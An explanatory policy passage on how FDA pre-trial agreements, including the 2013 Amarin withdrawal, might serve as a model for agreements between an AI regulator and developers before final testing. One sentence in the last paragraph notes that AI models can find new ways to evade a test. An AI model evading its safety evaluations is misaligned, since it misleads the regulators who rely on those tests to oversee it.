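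Once testing has begun, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows changes to the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division decides that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has since emerged. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still has to judge the results.

The agreement reduces the hold-up problem because the FDA can't easily wait until a company has paid for a long trial and then ask for a different one. The company can still fail under the agreement, so the FDA keeps its power to refuse a bad drug.

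The FDA used the second exception in 2013, when it withdrew an agreement with the drug company Amarin about a trial of a medicine that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial had met its target, but studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks in patients like those in the trial. Meeting the target therefore no longer seemed to show that the medicine would help them. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost.

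An AI regulator could make a similar agreement before a developer's final round of testing. It would specify the tests, the results that count as a pass and the safeguards each result would require. Executive Order 14409 provides for an early step in this direction by letting developers ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. But the order doesn't bind the government to any later requirement.

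The scientific exception would be much harder to write for AI. The FDA rarely learns in the middle of a trial that its measure of success is wrong, but AI evaluators often discover new ways for a model to evade a test or cause harm, so a test that seemed sound may be inadequate within months. If every such discovery released the regulator from its agreement, the agreement would barely bind it, but if none did, the regulator might have to accept results from a test it knew to be broken. A shorter agreement, covering one model and lasting a few months, would limit both risks.
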